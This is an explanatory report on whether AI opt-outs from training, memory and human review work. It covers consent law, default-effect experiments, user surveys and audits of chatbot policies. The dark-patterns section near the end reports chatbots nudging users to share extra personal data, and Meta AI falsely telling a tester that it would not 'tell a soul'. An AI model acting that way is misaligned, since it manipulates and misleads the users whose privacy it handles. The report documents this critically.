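# Do AI opt-outs work in practice? How refusals of training, memory and monitoring are offered, recorded and obeyed

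## What an opt-out promises and the steps at which it can fail

Under an opt-out, a practice applies to a person unless they refuse it. AI companies use opt-outs for training models on people's conversations, remembering past chats and recording screen activity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, notes in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools by default collect data on how people use them. EFF holds that people should always be able to refuse training on their conversations. Having a switch to opt out does not guarantee that the refusal takes effect.

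A hypothetical teacher uses OpenAI's ChatGPT on a free account and does not want her conversations to train future models. Sharing them for training is on by default. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, she can turn it off by opening Settings, selecting Data controls and switching off "Improve the model for everyone". This takes less than a minute if she knows where to look.

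OpenAI has to carry out the remaining steps, and she can see only that the switch is off. Its servers have to store her choice with her account, so that it applies on both her phone and her laptop. The software that gathers conversations for training has to check that choice and leave out her conversations, and it has to keep doing so over time, including after the app is redesigned.

Even an opt-out that works exactly as the company described can deliver less than the person wanted. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the opt-out covers only new conversations, so it doesn't apply to the chats she had last year. If she later presses thumbs-up on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

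### The terms

An opt-in, by contrast, applies a practice only to people who have agreed to it. OpenAI uses one for its business customers, and does not train on data from an organization that buys ChatGPT Enterprise unless the organization explicitly signs up. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also had an opt-in for training on user conversations until September 2025, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six chatbot developers' policies.

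A default applies to anyone who makes no choice. On the teacher's account, the default is that her chats may be used for training. A default can also be a refusal. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) looks at websites that signal to AI companies not to train on their pages, and attributes between 15% and 78% of those refusals to a setting chosen by the site's platform vendor. It is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as the site owner's decision.

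A forced choice is a screen that a person must answer before going on, with or without an answer already selected. An app forces a choice if, after an update, it opens on a full-page question about training and requires a yes or no. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, asks the owners of new domains a question during sign-up that is at least similar to a forced choice and leaves a record of an explicit decision.

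Training on user data means using people's conversations to adjust a model, as when OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on its users' chats. The training switch decides whether a person's chats may be used this way. Memory is a separate feature that stores facts or past chats and uses them in later conversations. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) built a demonstration assistant that stores in one session that the user is vegetarian and on a tight budget, then recalls it in the next when the user asks about restaurants. This doesn't require any change to the underlying model. OpenAI has separate settings for training and memory, so turning off training leaves memory as it was.

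Retention is how long a company keeps data, whatever it uses the data for. Google deletes saved chats with its Gemini chatbot after 18 months unless the user picks another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Human review means that employees or contractors read users' conversations. Google has reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

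People easily confuse refusals of training, memory and monitoring, but refusing one often doesn't refuse the others. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting stops Google from training on future chats, except for feedback. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may see some of them for safety reasons.

### Five steps

For a refusal to take effect, the company has to offer a way to refuse, the person has to find it, and the company has to record the refusal, obey it and keep obeying it.

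People cannot opt out of a practice if the company offers no way to refuse it. This is normal for some practices. Kochar and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026 and found a way to refuse human review in six of them. An opt-out can also cover only part of a practice. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own training control, so a person who has turned off the main switch has not necessarily refused training for voice mode.

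Finding an opt-out includes knowing that it exists, getting to it and finishing the process. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media complaints about AI, quotes a user who tried to keep messages out of training and was asked for screenshots showing that the company's models had the user's personal information. That is one person's account of one form, and more opt-outs are probably lost among people who never look for the control because a default is already set for them. *Who sets the consent signal?* found that most website owners whose platform leaves the choice to them never make it. Some of these owners surely have no objection to training.

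Recording fails when the choice isn't stored where the company's systems can look it up, or is tied to the wrong thing. A person who uses ChatGPT without signing in can turn off training, but the choice is saved only in that browser, so the default applies again on another computer. Simpler failures are also possible, such as a button that changes color but saves nothing, or an emailed request that nobody enters into the system.

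The hardest failure to see is when a company records a refusal but its systems act against it, because the person's settings page looks the same either way. This can happen without malice, for example when an engineer copies a batch of chats into a training set without filtering it, or when a contractor keeps receiving transcripts after the cut-off.

An opt-out can also fail after it has been recorded. Another user in *Move Fast and Mend Things* reported that privacy settings reverted after every major update, and had started keeping a dated list of changes to catch it. A company can undermine a refusal without changing the record by launching a new feature with a separate switch that is on by default, or by asking again every few weeks until the person gets tired and says yes.

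### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They describe 400 users of a product who want to opt out of training. The product offers the opt-out to everyone, so none of the 400 are lost at the first step.

| What has to happen | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| They want to refuse | | 400 |
| They know that they can | 50% | 200 |
| They complete the refusal | 50% | 100 |
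| The company keeps them on record as refusing | 90% | 90 |
| The company obeys the record | 90% | 81 |

Knowing and completing are both parts of finding, and the fourth row combines recording and lasting. The result is 81 out of 400 wishes, or about one in five. No single row looks alarming. A company that loses one refusal in ten at each of two technical stages has a bug to fix, and a setting that half of the interested people know about is arguably doing quite well.

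Because the rates multiply, the choice of which steps to improve makes a large difference. If the company recorded and obeyed every completed opt-out but changed nothing else, 100 people would get what they wanted. If it left recording and obedience at 90% and raised the rates of knowing about the opt-out and completing it to 90%, about 262 would.

The number of recorded refusals is also a poor guide to how many people object. If the product has 10,000 users, the company has recorded refusals from under 1% of them, although 4% want to refuse. An executive could quote the lower figure in good faith as evidence that hardly anyone minds.

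Of the 319 people whose wish is not carried out, 200 never knew they had a choice and 100 did not finish the opt-out process. The other 19 finished it and believe it worked, so they are the least likely to discover the failure, though they have the strongest grievance.

### Two legal models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) prohibits companies from processing personal data unless they have one of six legal bases. The two that matter most here are consent, which is an opt-in, and "legitimate interest", which is a form of opt-out. Under legitimate interest, a company judges that its reasons for using the data outweigh the person's interests and uses the data without asking, but the person may object. Google relies on both in Gemini, citing legitimate interests when it uses chats to improve its models, and consent for Memory and for the use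 of audio recordings to improve its services.

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, an objection to the processing of personal data must rest on "grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and the company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. *The right to object to processing of personal data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that companies must tell people about this right in their first communication with them and, where the processing happens online, provide an online way to use it. The law therefore requires companies to offer the right and gives people some help finding it, but a company can still lawfully refuse an objection that was correctly submitted and recorded.

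This part of the law may change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would amend the GDPR to say that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The European Commission's original proposal had listed an "unconditional right to object" among its safeguards, according to a document from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. Such a right would have worked much like the teacher's switch. In *AI*, a statement of October 23, the privacy group noyb complains that the member states' text only refers to the existing Article 21 right, which would apply anyway.

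Others see less of a change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news analysis, points out that many AI providers already rely on legitimate interest, though the legal basis for this is disputed, and that the text still requires companies to weigh their interests against the person's. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne as saying the package simplifies the rules while "maintaining established policy goals". The package is not yet law, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

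American privacy law generally lets a company use personal data once it has disclosed what it does, and leaves it to the person to object. Californians may tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* confirms that they can do this through Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal that tells every site they visit not to sell or share their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act* ties "sharing" to advertising that follows people from one context to another, which does not cover training. A company that trains its own models on its own users' chats therefore appears to fall outside this right, in which case any training opt-out it offers is voluntary.

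In that narrower field, California's rules cover more of the later steps. A business must now let people confirm the status of their opt-out, for example by displaying "Opt-Out Request Honored" on its site, according to guidance from CalPrivacy, as the California Privacy Protection Agency now calls itself. A business that knows who the consumer is may ask them to opt back in only once every 12 months, according to the agency's *What Is OOPS And How Does A Business Respond?* (OOPS stands for opt-out preference signal). The EU member states' position has a milder rule for cookie banners, under which refusing must take one click and the site may not ask again for the same purpose for four months. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over GPC.

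### What each kind of study can prove

Researchers check opt-outs in four main ways, and each reaches a different stretch of the five steps.

A document audit examines the text of policies, help pages and settings. It can show that a company offers a way to refuse, or at least describes one. Kochar and colleagues state that their audit captures the controls companies document, "not whether they work as described". The descriptions can also be incomplete. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* covered 28 documents and found that Amazon's written privacy policies did not mention AI training, so it relied on a notice in the interface of Amazon's chatbot.

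In an interface test, researchers act as users, try to opt out, and note the screens, the clicks, the wording and whether the setting is still off when they return. This is good evidence on whether a person *can* find and complete the opt-out, and some evidence on whether the service records it. It doesn't show how many ordinary users manage to opt out, because the testers know the control exists and have a reason to keep looking.

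A traffic audit measures what data a site or app sends after a person has refused. It can catch violations directly, such as an app that still sends a user's prompts to an advertising company after the user has said no. But it can't show what happens on the company's own servers. A chatbot has to send the conversation to its maker to answer at all, and the traffic looks the same whether the maker later trains on that conversation or deletes it.

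Controlled experiments randomly assign people to different versions of a screen, such as one with the box already ticked and one without. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers comes from the design. This is the best way to learn how much a default or a confusing label hinders people in finding the opt-out. The results reveal little about any particular company unless it ran the experiment on its own live product.

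The teacher would most like to know whether OpenAI trained on her chats. A membership inference test examines how a model responds to a particular text or image and estimates whether that item was part of its training data. But to know how often the test gives a false alarm, an auditor needs comparable models trained without the item, and outsiders cannot build those for a large commercial system. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) concludes on these grounds that the tests cannot prove that such a model was trained on a given item. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, cautions that a negative test does not show that an example was left out of training.

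Kochar and colleagues say that users can confirm an AI agent's session data is gone if the agent runs only on their own machine, because they can inspect the device. When the agent runs on the company's servers, users have to trust the company that the data was deleted.

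## Experiments on defaults and consent screens

Economists and psychologists have compared defaults for more than two decades, starting with pensions and organ donation. Their results are mainly relevant to whether people find and finish an opt-out, the stage that 300 of the 400 people in the invented example did not get past.

### Pensions and organ donors

An American 401(k) plan is a retirement account that an employer runs and workers pay into from their wages. Under most plans, workers used to have to sign up. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that in 1998 began enrolling new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk, low-return investment. After a similar length of time at the company, 86% of employees hired after the change were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired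 in the year before it.

A substantial fraction of the new employees kept both the default 3% rate and the default fund, although few of the people hired earlier had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

They compared people hired at different times, so something else that changed in 1998 could explain part of the gap, though probably not much, because the pattern recurs elsewhere. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied several years of records from three large firms with automatic enrollment and found participation above 85% at all three. Few employees opted out, and many stayed at a low default savings rate.

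Automatic enrollment may leave workers with lower total savings after a few years than a plan that makes them decide, according to simulations Madrian and Shea report in a passage quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011). Presumably some people who would have signed up for 6% stayed at 3% because it was the default.

Organ donation allowed a cleaner test. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked 161 people online whether they would be donors and varied only the default. Some had to opt in, some had to opt out, and the rest had a forced choice with neither answer preselected. According to *In the Literature* (2005), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, 82% agreed under the opt-out, 79% under the forced choice and 42% under the opt-in. The sample was small and the question hypothetical, but respondents could change their answer with one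 click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

The forced choice is the useful part for judging an opt-out because it shows what people choose when they have to answer. Here its result was close to that of the opt-out, which suggests that the opt-in understated people's willingness to donate.

### Why people stay with a default

In an article from Columbia Business School, Johnson gives three reasons why people stick with defaults. One is that "people are lazy" and put off filling in a form because it takes time. Another is that they read the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the form, as the employees did when they took 3% as advice. The third is that people judge a change from where they already stand, and they mind giving something up more than they enjoy gaining it. Someone the law already counts as a donor may see refusing as taking something away from patients,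 while someone who isn't yet a donor thinks first of what they would give up by donating.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a training switch. If effort is the main obstacle, moving the switch from a settings page into the chat window should raise refusals a lot. If people take the default as advice, refusals should depend on how far they trust the company. If people are avoiding a loss, the label could matter, because turning off "Improve the model for everyone" may feel like withholding something from other people. No published experiment appears to distinguish between the three explanations on a chatbot.

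### How large the effect is

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for behavioral research. On the usual conversion, an option that 30% of people would choose on their own would attract about 60% as the default.

The results varied widely, though. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose that option. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

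An average like this also depends on which studies get published. Studies in which a default had no effect may never be written up or accepted by a journal. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. When they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect fell from the original estimate of about 0.4 standard deviations to 0.04. They judged the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

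*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all the trials that two American "nudge units" ran for government agencies, published or not. Those trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for trials published in academic journals. Most of the government trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, so the comparison is better evidence about nudges in general than about defaults.

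The pension results are more reliable than the average. They come from company records of real money, and the jump of almost 50 percentage points at the company Madrian and Shea studied is far too big for selective publishing alone to explain. It seems safe to say that defaults matter, often a lot, but the effect of a particular default on a particular screen has to be measured.

### Registering as a donor and donating

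Johnson and Goldstein's best-known chart compares consent to organ donation across European countries. Germany, with an opt-in system, had a consent rate of 12%, and Austria, with an opt-out system, had 99.98%. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even well-known behavioral scientists misread the chart. It shows how many people the law counts as having consented, not how many donate, and in Austria that includes everyone who has never considered the question.

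Actual donations differ much less. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, estimate that countries with presumed consent have roughly 16% more donations, after adjusting for other differences between countries. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of this research, treats presumed consent as one of many factors that determine the number of organs donated, and recommends that governments also invest in the health care infrastructure that recovers the organs.

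A default can change an organ donor register overnight, but hospital staff still have to identify a suitable patient in time, and in many countries they consult the family. At that point it matters how the name got onto the register, because signing up tells relatives something about what the patient wanted, which presumed consent does not. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012. Among brain-dead patients who were medically suitable as donors, staff recovered organs 33 to 44 percentage points more often from those who had signed up, though people who register may also have relatives who favor donation anyway.

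Records of training opt-outs have the same weakness. Before the teacher in the earlier example found the switch, she would have looked the same in those records as a user who was happy to share everything.

### Cookie banners and dark patterns

Cookie banners are the closest thing to an AI training switch that researchers have tested at scale. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the consent notice on a live German website and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. Visitors were most likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen. They were more willing to accept tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

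Preselection made the largest difference. Many visitors left the boxes for the various purposes ticked when they started that way. Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% would consent to all the tracking if they had to tick every box themselves. That figure is surely low partly because ticking boxes takes effort, so the choices recorded overstate objection when boxes start unticked and agreement when they start ticked.

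For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the designs of consent banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum conditions they had drawn from European law. They then showed 40 participants banners that differed in one feature at a time. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge.

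The study had only forty participants, although each answered many banners. The first result still matters for AI products because participants could always refuse, but the option was one page further away, as most training switches are.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how the design of an offer affects whether people accept it. They told a sample of nearly 2,000 American adults that they could get a data protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee, though no such plan existed. The control group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A mild version marked acceptance as recommended, replaced "decline" with "other options", and asked people who chose that button to give a reason for refusing. In that group, 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version added a confusingly worded final question and pages of information with a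 timer that held people on each page, and 41.9% accepted.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one mostly didn't. A company that wants consent without complaints would therefore choose the mild design, and the problem would not appear in its complaint statistics. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. In a follow-up experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act at once did not help. California has since fined companies over obstructive opt-out screens.

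### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, an iPhone app could read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps, unless the owner had found and used the setting that limited this. Since iOS 14.5, Apple has required apps to ask permission. The prompt offers "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", with neither selected. This in effect replaced an opt-out with a forced choice on hundreds of millions of phones.

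The widely quoted opt-in rates come from companies that sell measurement software to app makers, not from Apple. Flurry, which Verizon then owned, reported in May 2021 that about 12% of users worldwide and 4% in the United States were allowing tracking. By the spring of 2022, its worldwide figure had risen to about a quarter. Other firms have published higher rates, partly because they measure different apps and count differently.

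Apple's tracking prompt was not a controlled experiment. Apple wrote the question, "track" is hardly a neutral word, and apps may first show their own screen arguing for consent. Still, most people had left the old setting unchanged, and most refused once they had to answer. In the organ donation experiment, forced choice produced a consent rate close to that of the opt-out default. With tracking, the rate was close to what an opt-in would produce. A forced choice therefore does not always favor the party asking. How many people would agree to AI training if they had to choose is an open question.

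Apple's system has another advantage over a website banner. When a person refuses, the phone itself withholds the identifier, so that part of the refusal doesn't depend on the app complying. Apps can try to recognize the phone in other ways. Apple's rules forbid this, but the person has to rely on the app to follow them.

### What chatbot users know

Surveys give different estimates of how many people know that companies may train on their chats. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, took a representative sample of 3,270 British adults and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British people who used one at least monthly. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* covered American adults whether or not they used AI.

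| Survey | Respondents | Knew that chats may be used for training | Knew they could opt out | Had opted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 UK weekly users, mid-2024 | 35.8% | 14.1% | not reported |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 UK monthly users | 75.8% | 28.9% | 7.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, June 2026 | about 47% | not reported | not reported |

The gap between the two British figures on training is probably due in large part to how the questions were asked. In a pilot, Malki and colleagues found that some people did not know what model training was, so they put a definition at the start of the survey. They then described a company using chats to train its models and asked whether participants had heard of this. It is fairly easy to say yes after that introduction. The two surveys' results are closer on the opt-out, which most users in both had not heard of or were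 not sure about.

Malki and colleagues come closest to following people through the early steps. Of their 211 participants, 61 knew that they could refuse and 15 had done so. (They report that three-quarters of those who knew had not used the opt-out, but give the count as 41 of 61, which is two-thirds. The 15 refusals imply 46.) The answers are self-reports from a paid online panel, so someone who had once changed the wrong setting would count as having refused.

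Some participants who left the switch alone did not want to refuse. When asked about training on chats, 73.9% of all participants were unconcerned or only slightly concerned. The other 26%, about 55 people, were at least moderately concerned. Even if all 15 refusals came from that group, at least about 40 concerned people had not opted out. That count is a better estimate of the problem than the 7% opt-out rate.

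DuckDuckGo found far more discomfort, with 58% of its respondents uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot that competes with the companies it asked about, and its survey also told respondents about chats being stored, subpoenaed and published. The 58% may be accurate for people who have just heard those facts, but it is less useful as a guide to what chatbot users ordinarily think. Still, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, participants on average agreed that they had privacy concerns about their conversations and disagreed that the chats would stay private.

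People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they do. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 American chatbot users how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, and 41% said likely or very likely. The researchers recruited participants through social media and their own acquaintances. The question also combined reviewing settings with changing them, and reviewing is much easier to promise.

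Even people who find the switch may misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page and asked what opting out of training would do. Just over half (54%) correctly said it would stop future use of their data but not remove what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data regardless. Interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) had already found confusion about how chatbots learn.

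### Two experiments with the training switch

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students work with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The students summarized documents and drafted emails that contained made-up personal details, and did not know the study was about privacy. The settings included a working training switch, on by default as in the real product, but nobody looked for it in the first session.

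In the second session, a privacy panel appeared beside the chat whenever a student tried to send sensitive information. It offered to disguise names and numbers and had a shortcut to the training switch. This time four students opted out and five kept the default, while one barely used the chatbot. One of the five said "I would opt out of this", then read the description, which matched ChatGPT's own wording, and decided to keep sharing. Another kept the default because the panel had already removed the important details.

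In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten students who might one day build chatbots went, as a group, from no refusals of training to four when a panel showed them the opt-out switch as they were about to send something private. The sample is too small to yield a rate. The panel always came second, so practice may have contributed to the increase, and the text was invented, so the students had less to protect. Two of the ten named the training opt-out as a form of protection before the sessions, and only one did afterwards.

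Seeing a privacy control can also unsettle people. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Each participant considered four of nine controls, such as deleting conversations, turning off memory or opting out of training, and rated how much each one would change their willingness to use an imagined new chatbot.

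The training opt-out's odds of a higher willingness rating were 0.31 times those for deleting conversations. The ratio for how protected people felt was 0.25, the lowest of all nine controls. Both ratios compare the opt-out with deletion, so they don't show that people would prefer a chatbot with no training opt-out.

The written answers help explain the low scores. Some participants did not understand training, and one was unsure whether it would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others understood it and resented it, with 24 describing the use of their conversations as a kind of unpaid contribution. Some learned from the switch that a company might train on their chats. About one participant in six thought that no control offered real protection. If this holds outside a survey, a company that displays its training switch prominently may lose trust that it would have kept by putting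 the switch in a submenu.

### The missing figure

No AI company appears to have published the share of its users who have turned off training. The closest figures are the 7.1% in Malki and colleagues' survey and a result from Kwesi and colleagues, who found that 14% of participants shown the training opt-out said they had used one for emotional conversations. Both figures rely on participants' memory, and the 14% comes from roughly 160 people because each participant in that study saw only four controls.

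*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and left out those of users who had opted out of training. This required a stored record of each user's choice, which OpenAI could also use to count refusals. The study is modest evidence that OpenAI records refusals in a form its systems can look up, and that at least one internal project obeyed them. It doesn't show that the training process also obeys them.

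Without knowing what share of users opt out, outsiders can't replace the invented percentages in the earlier table with real ones. Researchers can't tell whether a redesigned settings page led to more or fewer refusals, or whether two companies with the same default get very different results because one has made its switch harder to find. Regulators can't check a company's claim that its opt-out is easy to use against how many people use it. Figures from before and after a change of screen would be more informative than a single percentage, and a company that tested two screens on randomly chosen users would have the best evidence.

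The gap also affects what is known about chatbot use. Chatterji and colleagues' totals for ChatGPT messages cover every consumer account, but their breakdown by topic covers only people who had not opted out. This hardly matters if 1% of users have opted out, but if 15% have, and they are disproportionately lawyers, programmers or people discussing their health, the breakdown leaves out a good part of the most sensitive use.

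## Audits of the controls that AI products offer

AI companies don't publish how many people opt out, so outside researchers have focused on policies, help pages and settings screens. Four such audits appeared in 2025 and 2026. All four include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so they can be partly compared.

### Six companies' privacy policies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, introduced earlier, Jennifer King and four colleagues at Stanford University studied six chatbot developers. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

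For each company, the researchers started from the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to documents that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account and collected the policies they found during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They labeled the relevant passages by hand, mostly using categories from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels. They did not use a language model for the labeling because it might have made things up.

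The researchers concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Amazon is the least certain case, because they inferred its practice from a notice in the chatbot, and their summary table lists its default as "Not Specified". Some companies write only that they "may" use chats for training, which the researchers took to mean that a company does so unless it explicitly rules it out. That seems a sensible reading of policies written to keep options open, but nobody can confirm it from the policies alone.

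The companies differ more in whether people can refuse. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic described a way to opt out. Anthropic had previously used an opt-in, and the researchers accounted for the change before publication. They found no clear opt-out in Amazon's or Meta's documents. Their findings on Google are inconsistent, since the text groups it with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, while the table lists an opt-out. This is probably because Gemini's opt-out is part of a setting for saving chats, which is easy to overlook as a way of refusing training.

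Checking any of this takes a lot of reading. The researchers needed six documents to work out what OpenAI does with chats, and nearly every company's secondary pages described practices that its main policy left out. This also makes changes harder to notice because, according to the researchers, most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to secondary pages.

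AI companies differ in whether they train on teenagers' chats. Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. Microsoft states that it does not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18. Because Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not mention separate treatment for teenagers, the researchers inferred that these companies probably train on teenagers' chats by default. Google's rule shows that a company can use an opt-in for one group of users and an opt-out for everyone else.

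### Five chatbots in February 2026

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes in France, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Between February 1 and 23, 2026, he read the companies' policies, terms and help pages and recorded the warnings, switches and settings screens that users see. He covered only text chats by adults on consumer accounts, and left out Copilot and Meta AI because their privacy depends on the larger products around them.

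Including the screens let him ask what users lose by refusing. An opt-out that takes away a useful feature is harder to accept than one that changes nothing else.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | What a person loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Nothing stated; past chats stay visible |
| Gemini | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Saved chats; outside the UK and the European Economic Area, also features that rely on them |
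| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | No feature, but the choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps chats |
| Grok | Yes | Nothing stated; X and Grok's own site have separate controls |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |

According to the study's opening summary, every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, which goes further than this table. The evidence supports the claim for four of the five providers. DeepSeek's policy allows training and mentions a right to opt out, but Christakis could not find a clear description of the default or of where the control is. His footnotes link to a DeepSeek policy on a different web domain from the one Kochar and colleagues cite, so the document he read may partly explain the gap.

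Christakis's main complaint is bundled choices, in which one control decides two things. Gemini is his clearest example. Many people return to an old conversation to continue their work or follow up on a health question, and for that they need Keep Activity on. The same setting lets Google use the saved chats for training, so users can't keep their history and refuse the training.

A yes-or-no checklist can hide this problem. Gemini and ChatGPT both get a yes for offering an opt-out, even though a Gemini user gives up much more by refusing. Christakis uses ChatGPT's arrangement as the benchmark and recommends that every provider let people keep their full history with training off. He also criticizes OpenAI and xAI for letting a click on a feedback button override a user's refusal for that conversation.

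X's privacy settings let people refuse training on their Grok conversations, but X's terms, revised in January 2026, give the company a license to use prompts and answers "for any purpose", including training. Christakis thinks the license appears to undercut the setting. Comparing documents can't show whether X would rely on the license to train on conversations from people who had opted out.

### Who may read the chats

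All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, citing reasons that include investigating misuse, complying with the law and improving the product. Christakis found that they differ much more in how openly they disclose this. Google tells Gemini users in bold type not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic and OpenAI explain human review mainly in help pages and policies, and DeepSeek mentions it only in general terms.

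Google's warning is the most candid of the five, but it appears on a help page, Gemini's privacy hub, so people who never open that page may not see it. Christakis also doubts that a warning is enough. He cites a European regulators' task force on ChatGPT, which concluded that companies may not shift responsibility for complying with data protection law onto users by making them answerable for what they type.

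Google and Anthropic both disconnect chats from the user's account before reviewers see them. This helps, but the chats may still contain the user's name, employer or diagnosis if the user typed them. Users typically can't find out whether a company has selected one of their chats for review. Christakis recommends that companies notify users where feasible, or provide a log of who has had access.

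Christakis also asked each chatbot how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. All five answers began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or leaving out the most original details. Claude's answer included the path to the right setting. Christakis doesn't treat the answers as evidence of what the companies do, because chatbots make mistakes about themselves and he asked only one question on one day. Still, many people would probably look for the setting by asking the chatbot, so a wrong answer could keep them from opting out.

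### Dark patterns in chatbots

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected the dark patterns that researchers had already described on websites, in games and elsewhere. They kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five groups. They use "dark pattern" more broadly than most privacy law does, and include harmful behavior that a company did not intend, because a chatbot's answers come partly from its training.

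Nine of the 37 concern privacy directly. The names come from the earlier literature.

| Pattern | What happens | CDT's example |
|---|---|---|
| Default Sharing | The company stores users' data unless they act | ChatGPT saves chats unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat |
| Disguised Data Collection | The company collects data to "improve services" and uses it more widely | Meta AI does not let users opt out of training on their chats |
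| Privacy Zuckering | The product prompts people to share more than they intended | ChatGPT and Claude answered a question about furniture by asking for room dimensions and a budget |
| Just Between You and Us | The product implies that a conversation is private | Meta AI promised a tester that it would not "tell a soul" |
| Personal Information Public | The product exposes private data without clear consent | Meta AI's "share" button made chats discoverable by anyone |
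| Coercion | The company makes access depend on giving data | A researcher lost his chat history after turning off ChatGPT's data consent option |
| Safety Blackmail | The product asks for more data when someone is under pressure | After questions about lab results, ChatGPT offered to interpret the user's own report |
| Address Book Leeching | The company gathers contacts without meaningful consent | ChatGPT added a feature for finding friends who also use it |
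| Difficult to Delete | The company makes it hard to remove data | Google keeps some information about a person's use of its services until they delete their whole account |

CDT classes a tenth pattern, Bad Defaults, as a misleading design. The pattern covers settings that a company preselects in its own favor, and CDT's main example is the training switch that is on by default.

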